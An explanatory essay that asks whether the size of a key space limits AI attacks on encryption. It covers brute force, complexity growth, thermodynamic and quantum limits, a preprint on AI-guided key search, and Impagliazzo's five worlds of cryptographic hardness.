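# Does the size of the search space limit AI hacking? Encryption, brute force and machine cryptanalysis

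## What it means to break encryption, and why the number of keys matters

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Designers of modern encryption assume that an attacker knows everything about the method except the key, and they allow so many possible keys that nobody could try them all. AI systems now find flaws in software and, as of 2026, in some cryptographic designs. Does the number of possible keys still protect us from these systems, or does it only stop attackers who have no better method than trying keys one by one?

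### Keys and key spaces

A key is a piece of secret information, and the key space is the set of all possible keys. A four-digit PIN, for example, has 10,000 possible values. A thief who can try one per second will get through all of them in under three hours if the lock never shuts him out. This is brute force, or exhaustive key search, which means trying keys in turn without using any knowledge of how the lock works.

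Computers store keys as bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so an n-bit key has 2^n possible values. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys, and therefore the work of trying them all. Ten more bits multiply both by about a thousand. This rapid growth is called combinatorial explosion.

Public contests in the 1990s showed how long brute force takes in practice. In January 1997 the company RSA issued a series of challenges at different key lengths. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey last revised in 2001, records that a 40-bit key fell in three and a half hours, a 48-bit key in 13 days and a 56-bit key in about 270 days, even though far more machines worked on the longer keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, entered a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. It tested 88 billion keys a second and took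 56 hours to find a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government had adopted in 1977. A search covers half the key space on average. By Clayton's figures, the EFF's search was a little lucky because it had covered only a quarter, while the volunteers who won the previous DES contest had to cover 88 percent.

At that machine's speed, a full search takes 12 seconds for a 40-bit key and nine days for a 56-bit key. A 128-bit key takes about 10^20 years, nearly nine billion times the age of the universe, and a 256-bit key takes about 4 × 10^58 years. Faster chips shorten these times, but only within physical limits.

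All of this assumes that the attacker has to try every key. A thief who knows that the owner used a birthday has 366 PINs to try instead of 10,000. The PIN is no shorter, but its effective search space, the number of possibilities left once the attacker has used what he knows, has shrunk from about 13 bits to about 8.5. Cryptographers therefore rate a scheme by the work that the best known attack needs, not by the length of its key, and they express that work in bits of security. *Security strength*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines S bits of security to mean that breaking the scheme takes roughly 2^S basic operations. NIST no longer considers 80 bits enough.

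### How the attacker's work grows

How much a longer key helps depends on how the work required by the best attack grows as the key gets longer. Let n be the key length or another measure of the problem's size. Growth is polynomial if the work stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^3. It is exponential if the exponent grows in proportion to n, as in 2^n. Quasi-polynomial growth lies in between, with an exponent that grows only like a power of the logarithm of n. An example is n^(log2 n), which equals 2^((log2 n)^2).

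| n | Polynomial, n^3 | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log2 n) | Exponential, 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 262,144 | 2^36 ≈ 7 × 10^10 | 2^64 ≈ 2 × 10^19 |
| 128 | 2.1 million | 2^49 ≈ 6 × 10^14 | 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^38 |
| 256 | 16.8 million | 2^64 ≈ 2 × 10^19 | 2^256 ≈ 10^77 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 2^100 ≈ 10^30 | 2^1024 ≈ 2 × 10^308 |

When n goes from 128 to 256, the polynomial attack takes eight times as much computation, the quasi-polynomial one about 33,000 times as much, and the exponential one 2^128 times as much. A defender who faces only exponential attacks can therefore gain enormous safety from a slightly longer key, and modern encryption depends on this. A slightly longer key gives little protection against a fast polynomial attack, because an attacker can keep pace with a somewhat larger computer. A quasi-polynomial attack is harder to judge. It may be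 impractical at the sizes in use, as in the bottom row, but the defender would have to raise n from 1,024 to about 18,000 to get from 100 bits of security to 200.

These labels describe how an attack's running time grows as n increases, and they can mislead at any particular size. An attack that takes n^20 operations is polynomial, but at n = 128 it needs 2^140 operations, more than the 2^128 needed for brute force. Reducing the work to 2^(n/2) operations leaves an attack exponential but halves the bits of security, which can be enough for a scheme to be abandoned. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the proposed signature scheme in July 2026 after an AI system found an attack of roughly this kind.

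### The kinds of cryptography

Symmetric ciphers use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It scrambles each block of data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, respectively, and each round repeats much the same operation.

Public-key cryptography gives each user two related keys, a private one and a public one that anyone may know. Two computers that share no secret can use it to agree on one, which then serves as the key for a symmetric cipher. Because the keys are related, an attacker can try to work out the private key from the public one, and the scheme is safe only as long as nobody can do so. This is why key lengths differ so much between symmetric and public-key schemes. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of NIST's guidance, rates a 128-bit AES key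 at 128 bits of security. RSA, an older public-key scheme that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, needs a 3,072-bit key to match that and a 15,360-bit key to reach 256 bits of security.

Digital signatures use the same kind of key pair. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An attacker who can forge signatures can pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

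A hash function needs no key. It condenses an input of any length into a short output, and it should be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output (a collision). A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible outputs, but an attacker needs to compute only about 2^128 to find a collision, because each new output can match any of the earlier ones.

Post-quantum schemes are public-key schemes that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break RSA and the other public-key schemes in wide use. NIST is therefore standardising replacements for the signatures and key agreement in internet protocols such as TLS, which protects web traffic. It rates their strength in categories defined by comparison with familiar searches. Breaking a category 1 scheme should take at least as much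 computation as a key search on AES-128, and breaking a category 5 scheme at least as much as one on AES-256. Barker and Barker say NIST moved to categories because better factoring methods and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number for every type of algorithm.

Real systems combine these parts, and the weakest part limits the strength of the whole system. If two computers use the smallest version of ML-KEM, one of the new post-quantum standards, to agree on a 256-bit AES key, Barker and Barker rate the combination at no more than 128 bits of security.

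### What counts as a break

Researchers use the word "break" more broadly than newspapers do. Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, defines it as finding a weakness that an attacker could exploit with less work than brute force. If brute force takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack that takes 2^110 is a break, even if it needs impractical amounts of data or storage. Schneier calls such a result a "certificational weakness", evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

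Cryptographers compare attacks by the resources they need, including time, measured in operations, and memory, the amount of data the attacker must store. An attacker can often reduce one by using more of the other. For example, an engineer who distrusts 56-bit DES keys might encrypt everything twice, under two different keys, hoping for 112 bits of security. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can encrypt the message under all 2^56 possible first keys and store the results in a table. He then decrypts the encrypted form under each possible second key and looks for a match in the table, using a second such pair to rule out false matches. The attack takes about 2^57 operations, only twice the work of searching for one DES key, plus a table with 2^56 entries. The same method limits triple DES, which uses three 56-bit keys, to 112 bits of security instead of 168.

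The remaining requirement is data, measured by how many messages the attacker must see encrypted under the victim's key. Many attacks assume chosen plaintexts, which means the attacker can choose what the victim's system encrypts and read the output. This assumption favors the attacker, but it can be realistic, since a server may well encrypt text that strangers send it. Money helps least with this requirement, because an attacker can buy more computers, but only the victim's system can produce encryptions under the victim's key. A defender who changes keys regularly also limits how many messages are encrypted under each one.

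Researchers often make no progress against a full-strength cipher, so they attack versions with fewer rounds, or repetitions of the scrambling step, to learn how much safety margin the designers left. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for testing AI models on such problems, lists the best known attacks on reduced versions of AES. They take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. The smallest full version of AES has ten rounds. Going from six rounds to seven makes the attack infeasible in practice, so a published attack on seven of the ten rounds does not mean that an attacker is 70 percent of the way to breaking the full cipher.

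The seven-round attack takes 2^100 operations, which makes it a research result rather than a practical break. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second, about eleven million times the speed of the EFF's, would need about 40,000 years. Fluri and colleagues also list 2^97 chosen plaintexts among the attack's requirements, and a server that encrypted a billion blocks a second would take about five trillion years to supply them. An AI system has since found an attack that needs only 2^89 operations but 2^105 chosen plaintexts. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green judged neither figure remotely practical.

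The number of rounds can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list on Present-80, a cipher for small devices with an 80-bit key, covers 29 of its 31 rounds. However, it takes 2^78.87 operations, which is less than half the work of brute force but still the same order of magnitude, and it requires the encryptions of about 95 percent of all possible blocks.

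Researchers publish such attacks anyway because attacks tend to improve. Schneier notes that most breaks begin on round-reduced versions and reach the full cipher later, sometimes years later. An impractical attack does not let anybody read today's messages, but it is a reason to watch a cipher and perhaps to stop choosing it for new systems.

Attacks also differ in what they achieve. Key recovery yields the secret key, or something that works just as well, and lets the attacker read every message encrypted under that key. A distinguisher achieves much less. It tells a scheme's output, or its public key, from random data more often than guessing would. Distinguishing can still do harm. In one standard test, the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one and has to say which it was. A scheme that fails this test could reveal whether a voter sent "yes" or "no" without revealing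 any of the key. A distinguisher can also undermine the argument for trusting a scheme, because designers often base their security proofs on the assumption that no efficient distinguisher exists. An attacker who has a distinguisher may still need a great deal of work to recover the key, or may never recover it.

### Three routes for an attacker

An attacker who wants encrypted data can try every possible key, which is called brute force. He can also look for a shortcut, an attack on the mathematics that takes less work than brute force. Or he can bypass the mathematics and get the data or the key another way, such as with a stolen password or through a software bug. Barker and Barker warn that a program can implement a sound algorithm in a way that leaks information about the key. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction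 between bypasses and shortcuts. Anthropic's model first found programming errors in widely used encryption software, and only later found flaws in the algorithms themselves.

People who argue from combinatorial explosion think the difficulty of brute force settles the question, because an AI system would have to work through 2^128 keys like any other computer. Green gives more weight to shortcuts, at least in public-key cryptography, because he thinks too few people have studied the underlying problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. Many engineers who defend working systems think ways around the encryption matter most, since an attacker who can steal a key has no reason to search for one.

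## The case that no attacker can search a large key space

Suppose an attacker can only submit keys to a cipher and learn whether each one is right. Each failure then rules out one key and reveals nothing about the others. If the defender picked one of N keys at random, the remaining N − m keys are all equally likely after m failures. The attacker will therefore need (N + 1)/2 trials on average, whatever order he tries the keys in, and greater intelligence cannot lower that average.

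This is the strongest form of the limit argument. It is a theorem about searching, so it would apply to any future AI system as much as to a person working by hand. Its one assumption is that the attacker can only use trial and error. People who make the argument think that a good cipher comes close enough to leaving him no other method, and that the only remaining question is how many trials he can make.

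### How little faster machines help

A billion devices that each test a billion keys a second would together test 10^18 keys a second. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a full search would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. With a million times more devices, or more than 100,000 for every person on Earth, the search would still take about 11 million years.

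The extra machines achieve so little because a million is only about 2^20, so adding them helps the attacker as much as if the defender had chosen a 108-bit key and the attacker still had his original billion devices. In general, k searchers who divide the keys evenly finish k times sooner, which is the same as shortening the key by log2(k) bits. Valsorda works through a smaller case in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*. One processor that takes five nanoseconds per trial needs about 3,000 years for a 64-bit key. If 65,536 (2^16) processors divide the keys, each has 2^48 to try, which takes 16 days. The total work is the same, but a 64-bit key is now within reach, though a 128-bit key still isn't. The same rule applies to faster chips and to copies of an AI system that only guess keys. Copies that look for different ways into a network are doing another kind of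 search.

Bitcoin miners already run a trial-and-error computation on a very large scale. Each miner repeatedly changes a block of data and computes its hash, looking for a result below a target. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts the network's average speed between 14 and 27 November 2026 at 1,038 exahashes, or about 10^21 trials, a second. Mining chips can only compute hashes, so they couldn't test AES keys. But suppose somebody rebuilt the network to test one key for every hash it now computes.

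| Key length | Time to try every key at the Bitcoin network's speed |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 69 microseconds |
| 80 bits | 19 minutes |
| 112 bits | 160,000 years |
| 128 bits | 10 billion years |
| 256 bits | 3.5 × 10^48 years |

The second row helps explain why NIST gave up on 80 bits. Some systems still use short keys, and the limit argument does not protect them. Schneier's *Improvements in Brute Force Attacks* points to a paper on searching for keys with graphics processors. The targets include ciphers from mobile telephony and from TETRA, a radio standard that many police forces use.

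An attacker who doesn't care whose key he finds can also reduce the number of guesses he needs, without any insight into the cipher, by using what cryptographers call a multi-target attack. Suppose a trillion people (about 2^40) each encrypt the same known block of data under their own keys. The attacker encrypts that block under a guessed key and compares the result with all trillion ciphertexts at once. He should get his first match after about 2^88 guesses instead of 2^127, and the rebuilt Bitcoin network would make that many in three and a half days. The usual defence is to add a value to each message that differs between connections, so that a single guess no longer tests many people's keys. Valsorda says that TLS with AES-128 keeps a large margin against multi-target attacks for this reason.

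Better hardware also reduces the margin over time. The Bitcoin network computes about 2^95 hashes a year, so its speed would have to double 33 times before it could try 2^128 keys in a year. At one doubling every two years, that would take until the 2090s. This growth rate is generous at the moment, since the network has been shrinking. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report, quotes figures from the data firm Glassnode that put the network's speed in late November 8 percent below its level a year earlier. But a delay of several decades doesn't rule out every future attacker, so the argument also needs some limit on how good hardware can get.

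### What physics allows

Ordinary computers erase information when they compute. A NAND gate, one of the basic components of a chip, takes in two bits and puts out one, which is not always enough to recover the inputs. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

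If testing a key erases only one bit, 2^128 tests need a theoretical minimum of about 10^18 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in 31 years. Physics therefore does not rule out a search for a 128-bit key. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, Riedinger (2026) does a similar calculation for a 65-megawatt data centre that works on a single key for five years at this theoretical limit, and finds that its chance of success is about 1 percent.

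Testing a key takes far more than one erasure. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) cites a NIST estimate that a search for an AES-128 key would take 2^143 logic gates, or about 2^15 (33,000) gates for each key. If every gate erases one bit, the same power station would have to run for a million years. Real chips use much more energy still. The best mining machines use about 9.5 joules for every 10^12 hashes, according to D-Central's *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026* (2026). At that energy per trial, the power station would have to run for 100 billion years to complete 2^128 trials.

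A 256-bit key space is too large for even an idealized attacker to search. Erasing one bit per key would take 3 × 10^56 joules at room temperature, and the Sun will emit only about 10^44 joules in its entire life. Riedinger assumes the attacker can capture all the Sun's remaining output and release waste heat into deep space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, where erasing a bit takes about a hundredth as much energy. Under these assumptions, the attacker's chance of finding the key is still below 3 in 100 billion.

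The claim that thermodynamics forbids a 256-bit search is true only of conventional computers, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase any. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each calculation backwards. It could test a key, record the answer and then undo its steps to restore its memory to its original state. In principle, this would use almost no energy if the machine ran slowly enough. Nobody has built such a machine on anything like the necessary scale, and it would have to try just as many keys, so the same limits on time and number of machines would apply.

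### Quantum search

Quantum computers are reversible by nature, and they can also search in fewer steps. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, finds one right answer among N possibilities in about (π/4)√N steps. The computer starts in a combination of all the keys, each with the same small amplitude, a number whose square gives the chance of reading out that key. Each step runs the cipher on this combination, reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude, and then reflects every amplitude about the average. The right key's amplitude grows by roughly 2/√N each time, while the others shrink. After the last step, reading out the machine gives the right key almost every time. A 128-bit key takes about 2^64 steps, so people often conclude that a quantum computer would reduce 128 bits of security to 64.

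Valsorda calls this a misconception because the steps have to happen one after another, each building on the state the last one left. An attacker who wants to finish sooner can only divide the keys among several quantum computers, which helps much less than it does in an ordinary search. Dividing an ordinary search among 2^16 machines leaves each with 1/2^16 of the work. If 2^16 quantum machines divide the search for a 128-bit key, each has 2^112 keys to search and needs √(2^112) = 2^56 steps, only 2^8 times fewer than the 2^64 that one machine would need. The total work rises from 2^64 to 2^72. Using k quantum machines therefore shortens the search by log2(k)/2 bits, half as many as using k ordinary machines.

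Valsorda then generously assumes that the attacker's quantum computer can perform a million error-corrected operations per second, one after another, for ten years without a fault. In the best design he knows of, running AES-128 once inside Grover's algorithm takes 232 of these operations in sequence. To finish within the decade, the attacker would need about 140 trillion such machines, each with 724 error-corrected quantum bits. NIST likewise limits the number of gates a quantum computer could run in sequence, and the lower that limit, the more gates the attacker needs in total. If the attacker can run 2^40 gates in sequence, which NIST estimates would take about a year, the newer estimates in *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* imply a total of about 2^117 gates. NIST has therefore kept AES-128.

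Riedinger disagrees that physics rules out searching a large key space. He derives the least work that any quantum search must do in a given time, and the limit is very weak. If energy were the only constraint, a quantum computer with a 6.5-kilowatt supply could find a 128-bit key in under a nanosecond, and a 65-megawatt one could find a 256-bit key in under a tenth of a second. He concludes that keys would have to be about three times as long to give the protection against quantum attackers that Landauer's limit gives against conventional ones. However, his calculation assumes that the attacker has a physical system that picks out the right key directly, which he admits may be hard to build. It also leaves out the computation needed to run the cipher, which is most of what Valsorda counts. Valsorda's figures are therefore the relevant ones for choosing a key length today. Riedinger does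 show that the protection comes from engineering difficulty, since energy limits alone would not stop a quantum attacker.

The argument for a limit largely holds against quantum computers. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can search without clues in substantially fewer steps than Grover's, whose step count is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. Shor's algorithm breaks public-key encryption without such a search, by exploiting regularities in the mathematics that links the public key to the private one. By Valsorda's estimate, breaking AES-128 with Grover's algorithm would take more than 2^78 times as much computation as breaking a common type of 256-bit public key with Shor's, even though the public key is twice as long.

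### The one-time pad

One-time pad encryption is safe from any attacker, even one with unlimited time and any computer. It needs a random key as long as the message, and the two parties must never reuse the key. To encrypt a three-letter word, for example, the sender shifts each letter along the alphabet by a secret random amount between 0 and 25.

An attacker who intercepts the result can easily try all 26^3 = 17,576 keys, but this doesn't help him identify the message. Each key turns the ciphertext into a different three-letter string, so he ends up with every possible three-letter string, including YES, NAY, DOG and XQJ. Since the keys were all equally likely, he has no reason to prefer one string over another, beyond whatever he believed before he saw the ciphertext. Claude Shannon proved this in 1949. A superintelligent attacker would do no better, because the ciphertext does not contain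 the information he wants.

That key space has about 14 bits, less than a quarter as many as the 64-bit key that Valsorda's processors find in 16 days, so the pad's safety doesn't come from the size of its key space. The pad is safe because an attacker has no way to determine the message, however much work they do. With AES, a few blocks of known text normally fit only one key, so the message is protected only by the work of finding that key.

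A one-time pad requires a fresh key as long as everything the two parties will ever send, and they must deliver it in secret beforehand. Anyone who can deliver that much in secret can often deliver the messages the same way, so nearly all encryption uses short keys and relies on the amount of work an attacker would need to break it. The pad also doesn't protect against a thief who copies the key.

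### Hardness instead of intelligence

Adams (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in general in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published by the investment firm Pebblebed. Adams, who was at Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR, when it started in 2013, wrote the essay against people who fear that a superintelligent machine could overpower humanity. He complains that "intelligence" has no definition from which anybody could prove a theorem or compute a bound, so calling a machine superintelligent is not a precise claim about what it can do.

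Adams says computer science has a precise notion of hardness, which applies to problems rather than to whoever tries to solve them. The results of complexity theory, which studies how the work grows with the size of a problem, cover every possible method on any machine that works like the computers we know how to build. He gives three standard examples: finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, finding values that make a logical formula true, and packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. All three are NP-complete, which means roughly that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but nobody knows a quick way to find one. A quick method for any one of them would also give a quick method for the others.

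Adams says cryptographers have used this to their advantage by building systems that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. He thinks people who want to contain AI should do the same, and he expects AI systems to run into hard problems anyway, just as people do. He does not claim to have worked out the details of the analogy between cryptography and AI safety. He also concedes that nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard, though he says all serious researchers believe they are.

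The essay is most useful as a reason to ask for precise predictions. If someone predicts that a superintelligent system will read all our encrypted messages, it is fair to ask which problem the system will solve and in how many steps. Saying that the system will be very smart doesn't answer either question when the attacker's only option is to try 2^128 keys.

But Adams concludes more from NP-completeness than the theory supports. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and how the work grows as the cases get larger. Encryption depends on a stronger claim, that the particular key a computer has just generated is hard to find. The step from encryption to the world at large is weaker still, because for many of the things a powerful AI system might want, a good answer does nearly as well as the best one. A delivery company that cannot find the shortest route through 500 towns will use one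 that is 2 percent longer. By contrast, an attacker who has 127 of a key's 128 bits right, and does not know it, gets a decryption that looks as meaningless as if half the bits were wrong.

Attackers therefore care a great deal about partial feedback, a signal that part of a guess is right even when the whole guess is wrong. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks at its correct digit, a thief needs at most 40 trials, ten for each wheel.

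### Can a machine learn from wrong keys?

Gideon Samid, an engineer at Case Western Reserve University, thinks that AI can use failed guesses to guide the search for a key. Samid (2026) proposes a new method in *AI Brute Force Cryptanalysis*, a preprint posted in May without peer review. The attacker decrypts a captured message with m wrong keys and gets m wrong plaintexts. Before AI, he would have discarded these. Samid proposes feeding them to an AI system, which finds patterns in them and ranks the untried keys by their probability of being right. The attacker tries the most promising keys, adds the new wrong plaintexts to the data and has the system rank the remaining keys again. Samid expects this to find the key in "seconds instead of years". He adds that the cipher's complexity makes no difference, because the AI system uses only the cipher's inputs and outputs.

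If he is right, the limit argument fails, because it assumes that each wrong guess leaves the remaining keys equally likely. But he is certainly wrong that the method works on any cipher. In an ideal cipher, every key scrambles the data in its own way, chosen at random and independently of all the other keys. Decrypting with a wrong key therefore gives a random block that has no connection with the right key. Even a billion such blocks reveal nothing about the right key, so no ranking of the remaining keys can do better than chance. A method that ignores how a cipher works would have to succeed on this cipher too, but that is provably impossible.

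Real ciphers are not ideal. AES uses the same fixed algorithm for every key, so the output of a wrong key could in theory contain some trace of the right one. Cryptographers want AES to be pseudorandom. With any given key, a block cipher pairs each possible input block with a different output block, a mapping called a permutation. The cipher is pseudorandom if no feasible algorithm can distinguish it from a permutation chosen at random.

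Samid's method would give an attacker such a distinguisher. Given a sealed box that contains either AES with a secret key or a random permutation, the attacker could run the ranked search on a few of the box's inputs and outputs. If the search found a key that reproduced them, the box would almost certainly contain AES, because a random permutation is very unlikely to match any key. So if the ranked search finds keys much faster than brute force, AES as a pseudorandom permutation falls far short of the strength that NIST assigns to it. Nobody has proved that AES is pseudorandom, so this does not refute Samid's claim about AES in particular. But he is claiming a shortcut through a cipher that specialists have been trying to break since the late 1990s, and he has not said where the shortcut lies.

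The wrong plaintexts also add no information about the key, because the attacker computed all of them from the same captured message. Processing that message can bring out information already in it, but success then depends on exploiting a real weakness, not on the number of failures. To find a 128-bit key within 2^60 trials, the AI system's ranking would have to place the right key in the top 2^60 of 2^128 candidates, which amounts to learning 68 bits of the key from failures alone. No computer could write out a ranked list of 2^128 keys, so the system would have to produce the best candidates directly, for instance by predicting individual bits of the key.

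Samid reports no experiment. He argues by analogy with chess, translation and medicine, and admits that "nothing spectacular has been shown yet" in cryptography. The best support he cites is a 2019 paper by Aron Gohr, who used neural networks to attack a version of the small cipher Speck32/64 shortened from 22 rounds to 11. Gohr's search did learn from wrong guesses, but only about the part of the key used in the last rounds. If an attacker undoes a single round with a nearly correct guess, faint patterns remain in the data that a neural network can detect. This is real partial feedback, but it weakens as the number of rounds increases. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), a review, reports that neural networks have found patterns in shortened versions of Speck and a related cipher, Simon, but have shown no such ability against properly designed ciphers with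 all their rounds.

Samid also has a commercial interest in his argument. In his preprint, he recommends a family of ciphers that he helped invent, which hide a message among meaningless random bits, and the reference list includes a link to his patents. He could still be right, but his interest is a reason to want data.

The data would be easy to get. An experimenter could encrypt with full AES-128 and reveal all but 20 bits of the key to the program, leaving it about a million candidates. The program would try 1,000 wrong keys and rank the rest, and the experimenter would record where the right key came in the ranking, then repeat the test with 10,000 fresh keys. If the program has learned nothing, the right key will come halfway down the list on average, give or take about 0.3 percent of the list's length. An average position of 49 percent instead of 50 would be hard to put down to luck.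 The experimenter should also run the program on an ideal cipher as a control, where any advantage has to disappear, and then hide 24 and 28 bits to see whether the advantage survives as the key space grows. The trial decryptions would take an ordinary computer a few minutes, though the neural network would need longer. A success would give other cryptographers something to check, although a failure at 20 bits would not prove that the method fails at 128. Samid's preprint contains no such test.

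## The case that encryption rests on unproven mathematics

Samid has not shown a shortcut through AES, but nobody has proved that none exists, either for AES or for any other cipher or public-key scheme in wide use. Brute force always works eventually, so finding a 128-bit key takes at most 2^128 trials, but the least work needed is unknown. Critics of the limit argument accept its arithmetic about trying keys one by one, but doubt that a good enough mathematician, human or machine, would have to search that way.

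A problem can have a huge number of possibilities and still be easy to solve. The determinant, for example, is a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, it is ad − bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a table with 13 rows and 13 columns, for which the full formula has more than six billion terms. A method called Gaussian elimination gets the answer with fewer than a thousand multiplications. Changing every minus sign in the formula to a plus gives a different number, the permanent, which nobody knows how to calculate comparably fast. Both formulas have the same number of terms, so counting them would not have shown which formula had a shortcut.

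### Why a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, and in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Finding a key is in NP, because anyone who has a message and its encrypted form can check a key by encrypting the message with it. If P and NP were the same class, the work needed to find a key would grow only polynomially with the key's length, and longer keys would add much less security. Adams concedes that there is no proof that the classes differ. Michael Sipser of MIT, who worked on the question for years in the 1980s, says in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) that there is no road map to a proof.

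Such a proof would be of limited help to cryptographers because it would concern only the worst case, the same gap that weakens Adams's argument. A fast method might still solve all but one case in a billion. Encryption needs average-case hardness, which means that almost every randomly chosen key must be hard to find.

Encryption also needs hard problems with known answers, because the recipient must be able to solve the problem that the attacker faces. Cryptographers therefore look for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost every input. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one. Public-key encryption needs a trapdoor as well, which is secret information that lets only its owner reverse the function easily.

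An early public-key scheme shows how building a trapdoor from an NP-complete problem can go wrong. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a scheme based on the problem of finding which weights in a list add up to a given total. This problem is NP-complete in general, but the key's owner starts from an easy list such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, in which each weight exceeds the sum of those before it. A total of 39 must include the 30, because the other weights add up to only 26. That leaves 9, which must include the 7, and then the 2. The owner multiplies each weight by a secret number, keeps only the remainder after dividing by another secret number, and publishes the resulting list, which looks random. A sender encrypts by adding up some of the published weights. The owner reverses the multiplication and solves the easy problem to find out which weights the sender used.

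In 1982 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, found a polynomial-time way to undo the disguise without the secret numbers. This worked because the packing problems that the trapdoor produced were not hard ones. His attack did not make the general packing problem any easier.

A theorem about growth rates would also leave open whether AES-128, which has only one key length, has a shortcut at that length.

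### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo sorted these possibilities into five worlds, any of which could be ours as far as anyone could prove. He explained them with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who embarrassed his schoolteacher by adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 in moments. In the story, the teacher, Grouse, wants revenge, so he needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer he can show the class.

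| World | What is true there | What cryptography survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something just as useful to an attacker | None that relies on hard problems |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Practically none |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | None that relies on hard problems |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public | Symmetric encryption, hash functions, digital signatures |
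| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | All of the above, plus public-key encryption |

In Algorithmica, Grouse has no hope of stumping Gauss, who could turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding it. Computers would routinely design optimal chips and find mathematical proofs, and they would break any code just as easily. People could identify themselves only by physical means.

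Heuristica contains hard problems, but finding one takes about as much work as solving it. Grouse might need a week to think of a problem that Gauss could solve in a day. A defender who has to work that hard for every key is no better off than in Algorithmica, because attackers are usually willing to work harder than ordinary users.

Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. So people would have neither the powerful algorithms of Algorithmica nor any encryption.

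In Minicrypt, Grouse can finally set a problem that Gauss can't solve. He picks an answer, runs it through a one-way function and asks Gauss to reverse the result. Two people who have met beforehand and agreed on a short key can encrypt as much as they like, and they can sign messages that anyone can verify. But they can't set up a key with a stranger over an open line, which is what a web browser does every time it connects to a new site. In Cryptomania, they can. Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk aloud in class while Gauss listens, and end up sharing a problem whose answer only they know.

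The one-time pad works in all five worlds because it doesn't depend on a hard problem. A proof that P differs from NP would essentially rule out Algorithmica and leave the other four. According to the AI Frontiers essay *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), there is a broad consensus that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. It is much less certain which of the two we live in. Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best" because every scheme he considered secure in 1995 relied on factoring or a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Cryptographers have since developed schemes based on lattices and revived an older idea based on error-correcting codes, so one discovery about factoring would no longer break every candidate scheme. But they have not proved that the problems behind these schemes are hard either.

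### Why symmetric ciphers inspire more trust

Both parties using a symmetric cipher hold the key, so the cipher needs no trapdoor. Its designer can deliberately make the steps messy, as long as the recipient can undo them in order. Public-key designers don't have this freedom because they need a trapdoor, and Green says people have found only a handful of mathematical objects that provide one. These objects have structure that the key's owner relies on, and an attacker can study it too.

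In *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, Schneier (2018) asks what encryption would survive if aliens arrived with much better mathematics than ours. He thinks they might break public-key schemes, which he calls "all number theory". Symmetric ciphers are "so much nonlinear muddle" that he cannot imagine the mathematics that would break them all. They are also easy to strengthen. Adding one bit to a key doubles the computation needed for brute force but, by his rough estimate, increases the computation needed for encryption by less than a percent. If AES looked weak, designers could move to a variant with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds. AI Frontiers quotes this passage to support its warning about public-key encryption, but leaves out Schneier's remark that the idea of aliens breaking all encryption seems ridiculous today.

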